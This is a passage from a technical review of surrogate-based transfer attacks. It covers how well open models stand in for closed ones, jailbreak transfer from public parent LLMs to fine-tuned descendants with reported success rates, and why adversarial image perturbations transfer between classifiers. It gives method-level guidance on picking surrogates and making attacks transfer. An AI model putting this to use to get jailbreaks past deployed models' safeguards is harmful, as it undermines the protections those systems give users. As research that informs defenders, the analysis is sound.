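$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x) = (w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{false}}) \cdot g(x).$$

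If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" 0.05, then $\ell(x) = \ln 18 \approx 2.89$, however the remaining 0.05 is spread over other tokens. A positive value means "true" and a negative one "false". The decision boundary lies at $\ell(x) = 0$, and the size of $\ell(x)$ shows how far the model is from switching its answer. (The group also added up spelling variants such as "True" and "TRUE", which makes the last equality approximate.)

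The method fails when a model is nearly certain. The hosted models returned log-probabilities for only the top 19 tokens, and sometimes the less likely answer was not among them. On BoolQ the group excluded these cases, so the results underrepresent the prompts on which the hosted models were most confident.

### Agreement on answers and on what drives them

Chlenski and colleagues define prediction fidelity as the squared correlation between the log-odds of the surrogate $S$ and the target $T$ over all prompts:

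$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T).$$

This is the share of the variation in the target's log-odds that a straight-line function of the surrogate's log-odds accounts for. For attribution fidelity, the group deleted one segment of the prompt at a time, usually a sentence, and recorded how far the log-odds moved:

$$\Delta\ell(x,i) = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i}), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T).$$

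Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without segment $i$. BoolQ gave 27,516 such deletions. $F_{\text{attr}}$ is near 1 if both models rely on the same sentences to the same relative extent.

Across the 30 pairs of an open and a closed model, median fidelity was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions. Prediction fidelity ranged from 0.097 to 0.845, and attribution fidelity from 0.031 to 0.555. The smallest Qwen was a poor match for every other model. Across all 55 pairs, median prediction fidelity was slightly lower between models from the same developer (0.710) than between models from different developers (0.726), while median attribution fidelity was higher (0.489 compared with 0.439). Llama 3.3-70B tracked GPT-4o's log-odds slightly better (0.852) than GPT-4.1 did (0.838).

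Random variation in the hosted models explains little of the gap. When the group reran the same models, the results were consistent enough to allow an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913 for every pair, but the median across pairs was 0.451. Models could reach an agreement of about 0.175 regardless of what the deleted text said, mostly because deleting the question itself pushes every model away from its answer.

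Prediction fidelity is different from the fidelity that Jagielski's group defined. Theirs measures how often two models give the same answer, whereas $r^2$ doesn't change when the log-odds are shifted or scaled by a constant. If the target's log-odds were always $2\ell_S - 3$, $r^2$ would be 1, but the surrogate would answer "true" and the target "false" on every prompt with $\ell_S$ between 0 and 1.5.

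A high $r^2$ can also arise simply because both models usually answer correctly. Suppose two models' log-odds average +4 on questions where "true" is correct and −4 where "false" is, with half the questions of each kind. Within each half, their log-odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. Each model's total variance is then $4^2 + 2^2 = 20$, of which the models share 16, so $r = 0.8$ and $r^2 = 0.64$. Yet among questions where "true" is correct, one model's confidence would not help predict the other's.

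Real pairs are not that extreme, but the effect is large. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, $r^2$ was 0.66 over all questions and only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two answer classes. The medians for all open–closed pairs show the same pattern:

| BoolQ questions included | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
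| Both models right | 0.881 | 0.531 |
| Both right, answer "true" | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Both right, answer "false" | 0.150 | 0.489 |

The last two rows come closest to an attacker's situation, because an attack normally starts from an input that both models handle correctly. On such inputs, the surrogate's log-odds accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the target's, so the surrogate poorly predicts how near the target is to switching. It better predicts which sentences matter, accounting for about half of the variation. Restricting the inputs this way narrows the range of values, which tends to lower a correlation, and Chlenski and colleagues offer these rows as a diagnostic rather than as their main result.

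Deleting a whole sentence is also a coarse change. When the group deleted single words instead, the open–closed median for attributions fell from 0.404 to 0.130. Measurement noise can't explain this, because the fall was just as steep between open models, which give identical results on every run. In another test, the group took 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another and rewrote the instructions before each question. The resulting shifts in log-odds had a mean $r^2$ of only 0.092 between models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the figure was 0.095, even though their log-odds under the rewritten instructions agreed at 0.840. Jailbreaks change wording rather than remove sentences, so these lower figures are probably more relevant to them.

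These averages, however, cover arbitrary changes, and an attacker looks for the most effective ones. The group's case study of Qwen 2.5-14B and GPT-4o suggests that large effects are easier to predict. In the third of prompts where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. In that top third, a sentence picked at random would have matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which the two models would agree.

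The match was much worse when one of the six hosted models answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly. Even in the top third, the two relied on the same sentence in only 40 to 49% of these cases, compared with 66 to 80% when Qwen gave the same wrong answer. This supports the view of Jagielski's group that a surrogate for preparing attacks should share the target's errors.

Comparing predictions still works well for choosing among several candidates. Across the 55 pairs, prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity gave almost the same ranking (rank correlation 0.94). Someone who compares only predictions will therefore usually pick one of the better surrogates, but will overestimate how closely it follows the target.

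### Similar representations

Researchers with access to both models can compare the numbers each model computes internally when it processes a prompt. The usual measures compare how each model arranges a common set of prompts relative to one another. Researchers can't just subtract one model's list of numbers from the other's, because the lists may differ in length and the tenth number in one has no particular connection with the tenth in the other.

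*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. For each model, one subtracts the average hidden list from every prompt's list, then multiplies every pair of lists together number by number and adds up the products. The result is a square table with one entry for each pair of prompts, which is large and positive where the model represents the two similarly. Write $K$ for the surrogate's table and $L$ for the target's. Then

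$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tables are the same up to scale. If each model has just one number per prompt, CKA reduces to $r^2$, so prediction fidelity is CKA applied to the log-odds alone. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) reports that most convolutional image networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 with one another. It proposes that defenders test their models with both high-scoring and low-scoring surrogates.

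The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores most of the distances. For each prompt, one finds the $k$ closest other prompts in each model, takes the share that appear on both lists, and averages over all prompts. The following made-up example has four prompts, one hidden number per prompt, and $k = 1$:

| Prompt | Surrogate's number | Nearest in surrogate | Target's number | Nearest in target | Shared |
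|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: boiling an egg | 0 | B | 0 | B | 1 |
| B: cooking pasta | 1 | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| C: the capital of Peru | 10 | D | 5.5 | D | 1 |
| D: the river through Cairo | 11 | C | 3 | B | 0 |

Three of the four prompts keep their neighbour, so the score is 0.75. With $k = 3$ the score would be 1 for any two models, since every prompt's three nearest neighbours would be the other three prompts. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) also notes that in large sets the score rises toward 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the set. A score therefore means little unless $k$ and the number of prompts are reported with it.

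These measures matter for surrogates because of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever their architecture or training data. If so, strong open models should become more like strong closed ones without any copying. Later work has weakened the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise similarity scores by itself. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with what shuffled data would produce, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from global measures such as CKA, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts. Agreement on nearest neighbours survived, but agreement on the distances to those neighbours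 did not. *Back into Plato's Cave* compared language models with an image model and found that the neighbour trend also weakened when the set grew from about a thousand text–image pairs to a million.

Two models may be similar internally without being similar in the way an attacker needs. Chlenski and colleagues found that attention, the weights with which a language model's layers draw on different parts of the prompt, agreed closely among the five open models (median $r^2$ of 0.904). Yet one model's attention explained only 0.002 of the variation in another model's attributions. It was better at predicting the size of an effect, regardless of direction (0.20). Deleting a segment also moved the internal activations by similar amounts in different models (0.843), but the models agreed much less on whether the movement was towards "true" or "false" (0.201).

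An attacker cannot check most of this on a closed model anyway:

| Measure | What it needs from the target | Available for a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identical answers | Answers | Yes |
| Prediction fidelity | Log-probabilities of both answers | Only if the interface returns them |
| Attribution fidelity | The same, for the original and each altered prompt | Only if the interface returns them |
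| Agreement on attention or on shifts in hidden numbers | Internal values | No |
| CKA and mutual nearest neighbours | Hidden numbers for every prompt | No |

The target's owner can compute all of these measures against any open-weight model. Similarity between the two models' representations may also help predict which jailbreaks transfer, but an outsider would have to estimate that similarity from other models.

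### A closed product with a public parent

Some closed products are much closer to an open model than the models in any of these pairs are to each other. A company can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on private data and sell access to the result. The fine-tuned weights are private, but an attacker who knows which open model they came from can use that model as a surrogate.

Early research on image models suggested that attackers could use a public model as a surrogate for systems built on it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial examples transferred better between a model and its fine-tuned version than between independently trained networks. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that attacks prepared on public image models also disrupted systems built on those models for other tasks, such as captioning pictures and answering questions about them.

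Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, ran the corresponding test on language models. They took eight public chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. This gave them 40 targets. They then prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests with a well-known gradient attack, once on the public parent and once, for comparison, on the fine-tuned model itself. An automatic judge decided whether each reply was harmful. The table shows the average success rate on the five descendants of each parent:

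| Parent | Prepared on the parent | Prepared on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% |

On average, attacks prepared on the parent succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 50% for attacks prepared with direct access to the target's weights. These rates are shares of all the prompts prepared, including those that failed on the parent, and a prompt from the parent counts as a success only if it worked on both models. The share of working jailbreaks that transferred is therefore higher than the rates in the first column. For instance, if the attack worked on the Llama 2 7B parent about as often as on its descendants, roughly half of the successful prompts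 transferred.

Comparing the models' answers to plain harmful requests would not have revealed this gap. Without a jailbreak, parents and descendants refused nearly all of these requests, and the two Llama 2 parents and their descendants refused every one. A parent and its descendant could agree almost perfectly on plain requests and still differ on many altered prompts just across the refusal boundary.

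Testing with a weak attack also underestimates how much a parent model helps an attacker. Tan and colleagues designed another attack to transfer from parent to descendant, and it succeeded on 63 to 89% of requests without access to the target. For all eight parents, its success rate was higher than the basic attack's with full access to the target's weights. In a test on one descendant of each parent, further training on human preferences, which developers use to make models safer, lowered the new attack's average success rate only from about 75% to 67%. The group also found that a simple classifier using the Llama 2 7B parent's hidden states could predict with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would transfer to a descendant not included in the classifier's training, so some of what determines transfer is evidently already present in the parent.

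However, the targets were models the group had fine-tuned itself, and only lightly. Each was trained in a single pass over 8,000 to 80,000 examples, which took about 45 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors. Longer training may move a company's model further from its parent, and commercial services can add filters that the experiment did not include. The attacker also has to know or guess which parent the company used.

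Guessing the target's model family may not be enough. The group prepared the basic attack on Llama 2 7B together with Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama 2. The attack succeeded on 40.2% of requests against descendants of Llama 2 7B, but on only 0.6% against descendants of Llama 2 13B. The 13B model has the same developer and a similar design, but its weights were trained separately.

Using the target's own parent as the surrogate mattered less with the group's stronger attack. The parent was usually the best choice, but many mismatched pairs still exceeded 60%, and jailbreaks prepared on Qwen 7B worked better against DeepSeek's descendants than against Qwen's own. *As Firm As Their Foundations* reports similar exceptions among image models, where attacks prepared on a different architecture sometimes did more damage than attacks prepared on a matching one. A close relative is therefore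 a good first choice of surrogate, but other factors also affect how well attacks transfer.

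## Why an attack on one classifier works on another

For small changes to an image, a short calculation predicts how much an attack chosen on the surrogate will harm the target. Write $g_S$ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at an image $x$, and $g_T$ for the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss, so the alteration is $\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_S)$. Close to $x$, the target's loss changes almost in proportion to the alteration, which gives

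$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_T \approx g_T \cdot \delta = \epsilon\; g_T \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_S).$$

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A pixel raises the target's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there, and lowers it if the signs differ. Let $\|g_T\|_1$ be the sum of the target's gradient entries, ignoring their signs, and let $a$ be the share of that sum on pixels where the two models agree. Then

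$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_T \approx \epsilon\,\|g_T\|_1\,(2a-1).$$

At $a = 1$, the step is as strong as one chosen with the target's own weights. At $a = \tfrac12$, the gains and losses cancel, and below that the step makes the target more confident in the correct answer.

For example, the surrogate and the target might both be linear classifiers with three inputs. Each outputs "positive" when the weighted sum of its inputs, called the margin, is above zero. The surrogate's weights are all positive, so an attacker lowers its margin by reducing every input by the same amount.

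| | Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, −1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Margin at (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Margin after a step of 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Margin after a step of 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The smaller step changes only the surrogate's classification. The target has a negative weight on the second input, so lowering that input raises the target's margin and undoes part of the attack. Per unit of step, the surrogate's margin falls by 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while the target's falls by only 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The larger step changes both classifications. An attacker who knew the target's weights would raise the second input instead, and a step of 0.1 would then be enough to change the target's classification.

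The surrogate misclassifies the input just past a step of 0.075, and the target does so just past 0.15. An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate is wrong has therefore gone only about half as far as needed to fool the target. Attackers who want their attack to transfer usually use the whole permitted change, to make the surrogate as wrong as possible.

Real images need much less agreement than this example because they have so many pixels. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the target's gradient entries are all about the same size, the square-root rule from Goodfellow's linear example applies, and random signs typically achieve about 1/388 of the full effect. A surrogate that gets 55% of the signs right achieves a tenth of the full effect, nearly 40 times as much as random signs, because its small advantage on each value adds up across the image.

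### Testing the gradient account

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same kind of result for alterations whose ordinary (Euclidean) length is at most $\epsilon$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_T \approx \epsilon\,\|g_T\|_2\,\cos\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, and its cosine is their alignment. The length of the target's gradient, $\|g_T\|_2$, measures how sensitive the target is to attack and doesn't depend on the surrogate. In the example above, the cosine is 3/6, so an attack of this kind would also be half as effective on the target as one made with the target's own weights.

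To test the formula, the group trained several types of classifier, including support vector machines, logistic regressions and small neural networks, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. It trained a complex and a simple version of each type. The simple version had stronger regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model's scores smooth. The group trained the surrogates on 5,900 images that it had not used to train the targets, and the attacker sent the targets no queries.

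Alignment between the surrogate's gradients and the target's predicted transfer well. When the gradients pointed in similar directions, the alterations made on the surrogate resembled those made on the target and came closer to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Within each type of model, the complex version had larger gradients and was easier to fool.

The simple versions made better surrogates, even when they learned from only a fifth of the data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. A complex model's loss has many small peaks whose positions depend on the particular training images, and an attack can climb a peak that the target doesn't have. They retrained each surrogate on ten different samples and recorded how much its loss at a given image varied. Attacks built on surrogates with more variable losses transferred worse. Papernot's experiments partly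 fit this pattern. After 800 queries, logistic regressions were better surrogates than neural networks for both Amazon's and Google's classifiers. But the smoother surrogates needed larger changes to an image before they gave a wrong answer, which matters when the permitted change is small.

The main findings held on a second task, detecting malicious Android apps from 5,000 yes-or-no features. The attacker could add up to 30 features per app but remove none, so that the malware would keep working. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no gradient to align with, yet attacks made on other models easily fooled them on digits. One tree distinguished 8 from 9 by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests held up much better on malware, where the attack changed only a few features. Gradient alignment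 evidently doesn't explain every transfer, because a target can also fail when an attack changes so many inputs that some cross a threshold by chance.

An outsider can't measure how closely a surrogate's gradients align with the target's without access to the target's gradients. This alignment explains why one surrogate worked better than another, but an attacker choosing between surrogates has to rely on indirect signs such as smoothness.

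### What separately trained models share

The formula doesn't explain why two models trained separately would have similar gradients. Demontis and colleagues recount one answer from Tramèr and others, who observed that different models may learn decision boundaries that cross or run close together, and that adversarial examples transfer better when they do. Many different alterations to an image can also fool a classifier, and the more of them that fool the surrogate, the more likely it is that some also fool the target. In the example with three inputs, lowering the first and third inputs by 0.11 each and leaving the second alone fools both classifiers. The attacker missed this smaller change by taking the best step for the surrogate alone.

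Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that attacks transfer because different models learn the same patterns from their data. Ordinary photographs contain patterns, such as faint textures that people ignore, that predict the class well but can be reversed by a tiny change. Models trained only for accuracy on similar photographs tend to use the same patterns, so an attack that reverses one of them misleads both models. To test this, the group altered images until a classifier saw a different class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new classifier on them. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new classifier still did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the class.

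If the features account is right, a model hardened by training on attacked images should be mostly unaffected by attacks that rely on fragile patterns. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared an ordinary and a hardened version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 500 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly. An attacker with the ordinary version's weights used projected gradient descent (PGD) to change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. All of the altered images fooled the ordinary version, but only 0.4% fooled the hardened one. The shared architecture hardly helped the attack transfer, as the features account predicts.

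Another result in the same paper fits this explanation less well. The group marked each pixel value as raising the loss, lowering it or having almost no effect, and compared these maps between models. The maps of hardened classifiers resembled one another, even across architectures, but the similarity between the maps of ordinary classifiers was close to zero. If ordinary models relied on the same fragile patterns, their maps should agree at least somewhat. A similarity near zero can still include a slight agreement that adds up over 150,000 values. PGD attacks did transfer between ordinary models of different architectures, but only on 2.8% of images. The shared patterns are probably a small part of what each ordinary model uses.

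### Attacks that fit the surrogate too closely

An attack that works better on the surrogate can work worse on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues compared many published attacks under the same conditions, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255 (*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, 2026). The table gives the share of altered images that each system misclassified. The last column averages the results for seven other classifiers and five defences.

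| Attack | Surrogate | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| One large step (fast gradient sign method) | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Small repeated steps | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| Small repeated steps with momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| Steps that seek a flat region of high loss | 99.9% | 49.8% |

Repeating the step doubled the success rate on the surrogate but reduced it elsewhere. With many small steps, an attack can follow every bend in the surrogate's loss, including the bends that no other model has. Momentum smooths the path by mixing each new gradient with the earlier ones:

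$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $m_t$ is the running total after $t$ steps, $\mu$ sets how much of it carries over, and $\Pi$ again keeps the image within the permitted distance. Directions that many gradients share build up in the total, while any that appears in only one soon fades.

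The attack in the last row looks for an altered image whose loss stays high even after the small change that lowers it most. The target's loss surface is similar to the surrogate's but not identical, so an image on a wide plateau of high loss will probably still fool the target, while one on a narrow peak may not. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding about smooth surrogates. An attacker can choose a surrogate without narrow peaks or use an attack that avoids them.

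### Several surrogates at once

An attacker with several surrogates can add up their gradients and use the sum to choose a step. Suppose the attacker in the worked example finds a second surrogate with weights (2, −2, −1). It has the wrong sign on the third input, and a step of 0.1 against it alone leaves the target's margin at 0.1, the same as with the first surrogate. But the two sets of weights add up to (3, −1, 1), whose signs all match the target's, because each surrogate has the wrong sign on a different input and the other has a larger weight there with the right sign. A step of 0.1 based on the sum takes the target's margin to −0.1.

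A simple model shows how much this can help. Suppose that every gradient consists of a part common to all models and a part of the model's own, that the models' own parts are unrelated, and that all gradients have equal length. If the cosine between any two models' gradients is $c$, the average gradient of $K$ surrogates has a cosine of

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)/K}}$$

with the target's. For $c = 0.1$, four surrogates raise the cosine to 0.18 and sixteen raise it to 0.25. No number of surrogates can take it past $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, because the target's own part remains unknown.

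Surrogates with the same architecture or training data are likely to share quirks that the target lacks. Averaging across the surrogates doesn't remove those quirks, so attackers mix architectures. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) describes ensemble attacks as combining gradients from several architectures to reduce the bias of any one model.

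### Attacks that aim for a chosen class

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer. If an attacker weakens the evidence that a photograph shows a husky, the surrogate may label it "wolf" and the target "malamute", in which case the untargeted attack has worked on both. An attacker who wants the label "teapot" has to add evidence for a teapot that also works on the target. The surrogate's teapot region must lie in the same direction from the image as the target's, and with a thousand classes, the altered image could land in many other regions instead.

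*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found in tests that untargeted adversarial examples transferred easily between models, but targeted ones almost never kept the attacker's chosen label unless the attack used several surrogates together.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured the difference with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and three ordinary models of other architectures as targets. The table shows the average share of the 500 images on which each attack succeeded against the targets. The three attacks listed below PGD were designed to transfer. BFA disrupts the surrogate's internal features, MEF searches for flat regions, and OPS tries transformed copies of the image.

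| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

Targeted PGD succeeded 99.4% of the time on the surrogate itself, so its failure to transfer wasn't due to a weak attack. That is less clear for BFA, which reached the chosen class on only 27% of images even on the surrogate. The paper lists ten steps for both kinds of attack, while the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues uses 300 for targeted attacks. More steps might have narrowed the gap. Even OPS succeeded on only 0.3% of images when it had to reach a chosen class within the smaller limit.

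Most researchers test untargeted attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range. These conditions produced the highest rates, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that such rates may come from damage to the picture that would confuse any model, and may not show that the models share a weakness.

Their own figures suggest that damage of this kind is only part of the explanation. PGD had the same limit but fooled the targets on only 6.2% of images, so a change of that size doesn't confuse other models by itself. The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% at the smaller limit doesn't show which explanation is right, because a change that exploits a shared weakness can also fail if it is too small. In the worked example, a step of 0.1 failed on the target and a step of 0.2 in the same direction succeeded. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help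 separate the two explanations. The targeted result for OPS is better evidence of a shared weakness, because random damage would lead to the chosen class only about once in a thousand tries, and OPS reached it in more than one in nine.

The success rates usually reported for transferred attacks are much higher than an attacker can expect when they need one particular wrong answer or have to keep the changes hard to see.

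### Whether hardened models make better surrogates

Demontis and colleagues found that smooth models make good surrogates. Training a model on attacked images makes it smoother, so a model hardened this way might also be a good surrogate. Two recent studies appear to disagree about this.

Awad and colleagues used four small architectures, each in an ordinary and a hardened version, as surrogates to attack larger models, also in both versions. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients, combines momentum with gradients averaged over darker copies of the image. They tested it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Attacks prepared on the hardened surrogates did more damage to both ordinary and hardened targets than those prepared on the ordinary surrogates.

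In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks on 181 public models, taking the defended ones from RobustBench, a public collection. They limited perturbations to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They concluded that the surrogate's robustness matters little.

The studies are easier to compare by how many percentage points the attack lowered the target's accuracy. The ranges cover the weakest, median and strongest of the available defended surrogates.

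| Surrogate and target | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary against ordinary | 45 | 33 | 71 |
| Hardened against ordinary | 52 | 5 to 8 | 15 to 22 |
| Ordinary against hardened | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Hardened against hardened | 51 | 3 to 4 | 7 to 9 |

Across the studies, attacks built on a hardened surrogate do two to four times as much damage to hardened targets as attacks built on an ordinary one. Mądry's group saw the same pattern in 2017, when attacks from an ordinary copy barely affected their hardened network. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that robustness matters little, but their conclusion is about whether a more strongly defended surrogate beats a less strongly defended one. It therefore doesn't contradict Awad's comparison of hardened with ordinary models.

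The evidence for that narrower conclusion is also thin. Fenaux's group chose ten defended CIFAR-10 models of increasing robustness and used each as a surrogate to attack the other defended models. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected. In the main experiment, attacks from the least robust defended surrogate did the least damage to defended targets on average, on both datasets.

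The two studies do conflict over ordinary targets. Hardened surrogates were slightly better than ordinary ones in Awad's tests and far worse in Fenaux's. The choice of models may explain some of this. Awad's group compared two versions of the same architecture, whereas Fenaux's group took its ordinary surrogates from the original attack papers where it could, so its ordinary and defended surrogates also differed in other ways. But results from LGV, one of the nine attacks, suggest that the hardening itself was the main reason Fenaux's defended surrogates did worse. LGV first trains the surrogate further by ordinary means, which probably removes much of its hardening. With LGV, the median and strongest defended surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 targets by 86 and 90 points, close to the 92 points from an ordinary surrogate. None of the other eight attacks lowered it by more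 than 27 points with a defended surrogate.

A more likely explanation is the size of the permitted change. A hardened surrogate does not rely on fragile patterns, so an attack on it has to alter coarser features, such as the shape of an animal's head. Awad's group saw a hint of this in a picture of an ostrich, where the hardened model relied on the head, body and legs and the ordinary one on feather texture and background. A limit of 16/255 leaves room to alter such coarse features, which misleads most models. At 4/255 there is too little room, but an attack on an ordinary surrogate can still exploit the fragile patterns that ordinary targets use.

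Results from Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest the same. At a limit of 16/255, plain PGD on a hardened Swin-B, a newer type of image model, fooled ordinary classifiers on 78.5% of images, compared with 6.2% for PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, PGD on the hardened ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on only 5.6%. These runs used different surrogates, so they don't isolate the effect of the limit. Rerunning Awad's eight surrogates at 4/255 would isolate it.

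The degree of hardening may also matter. Awad's group trained its models against changes of only 2/255, but the attack was later allowed changes of 16/255. When attackers had these models' own weights, changes of 5/255 were enough to cut the models' accuracy below 13%. The models were hardened compared with ordinary ones, but not against changes as large as 16/255.

Even in Awad's tests, hardening was not always the best choice. Attacks made with the ordinary version of EfficientNet-B0, a small network, cut the average accuracy of ordinary targets to 22.8%, lower than three of the four hardened surrogates did. In three of the four families, the ordinary surrogate was also more effective than the hardened version against a larger ordinary model from the same family. For example, the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 cut the accuracy of the ordinary EfficientNet-B7 to 14.35%, compared with 22.90% for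 the hardened B0. An attacker who knows nothing about the target might choose a hardened surrogate if large changes are acceptable. If the changes have to be small, Fenaux's results favour a surrogate that matches the target's defences, which gives the target's owner a reason to keep those defences secret.

### What counts as a successful transfer

Studies of image classifiers also differ in the denominator they use for success rates and in which mistakes they count. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, each attack's published average includes its success rate on the surrogate, whose weights the attacker has. The attack with small repeated steps averages 27.7% with the surrogate included and 21.7% without it.

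A target's ordinary mistakes can also look like successful attacks. One hardened classifier in that benchmark misclassified 40.0% of images altered in one step, 39.7% after repeated steps and 40.6% with momentum. The success rates of these attacks differ a lot on other targets, so the hardened classifier would probably have misclassified most of those images without any alteration. Awad's raw figures have the same problem. Attacks from ordinary surrogates left the hardened targets with 48% accuracy, which looks like a 52% success rate. But these targets classified only 64% of unaltered photographs correctly, so the attacks lowered accuracy by 16 points.

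Fenaux's group deals with this by reporting each target's error rate without an attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues do so by using only images that every model classifies correctly. The second method probably lowers transfer rates, because images that many models classify correctly tend to lie further from those models' decision boundaries.

Some studies also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a white-box attack, which uses the target's own weights. Among four hardened classifiers at 4/255, PGD transferred on 5.8% of images on average. White-box PGD fooled these classifiers on only 14 to 42% of images, and dividing by those rates gives an average of about 18%. For ordinary models, where white-box PGD nearly always succeeds, the 2.8% from earlier would barely change. The adjusted figures show that hardened models share more of their remaining weaknesses than ordinary models do,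 but the raw 5.8% is the better guide to an attacker's chances.

The surrogate and the target may even share parts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report an average transfer rate of 80.4% for attacks on purifiers, which clean up an image before it reaches a classifier. They used the same ResNet-50 classifier on both sides to isolate the purifiers, so the attacker already had the target's classifier. They point out that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, and when the surrogate used a simple averaging filter, the attack succeeded on only 7.4% of images against one of the stronger purifiers. Because the classifier was shared, the 80.4% is weak evidence of how well attacks transfer to a closed service whose classifier the attacker has never seen.

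Test conditions can also make attacks look too weak. According to Fenaux's group, existing benchmarks use only attacks prepared on ordinary surrogates. The best such attack lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 points, while the best attack prepared on a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.2 points. A company that tested its defence only with ordinary surrogates would have missed nearly three quarters of that loss.

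## Transfer between language models

The gradient calculation for image classifiers assumes changes small enough that the target's loss responds roughly linearly. In text, an attacker has to replace whole tokens, which is often too large a change for that assumption to hold. The surrogate and the target may also split the same text into different tokens. Because the attacker can transfer only a string of characters, the target may receive a different token sequence from the one that worked on the surrogate.

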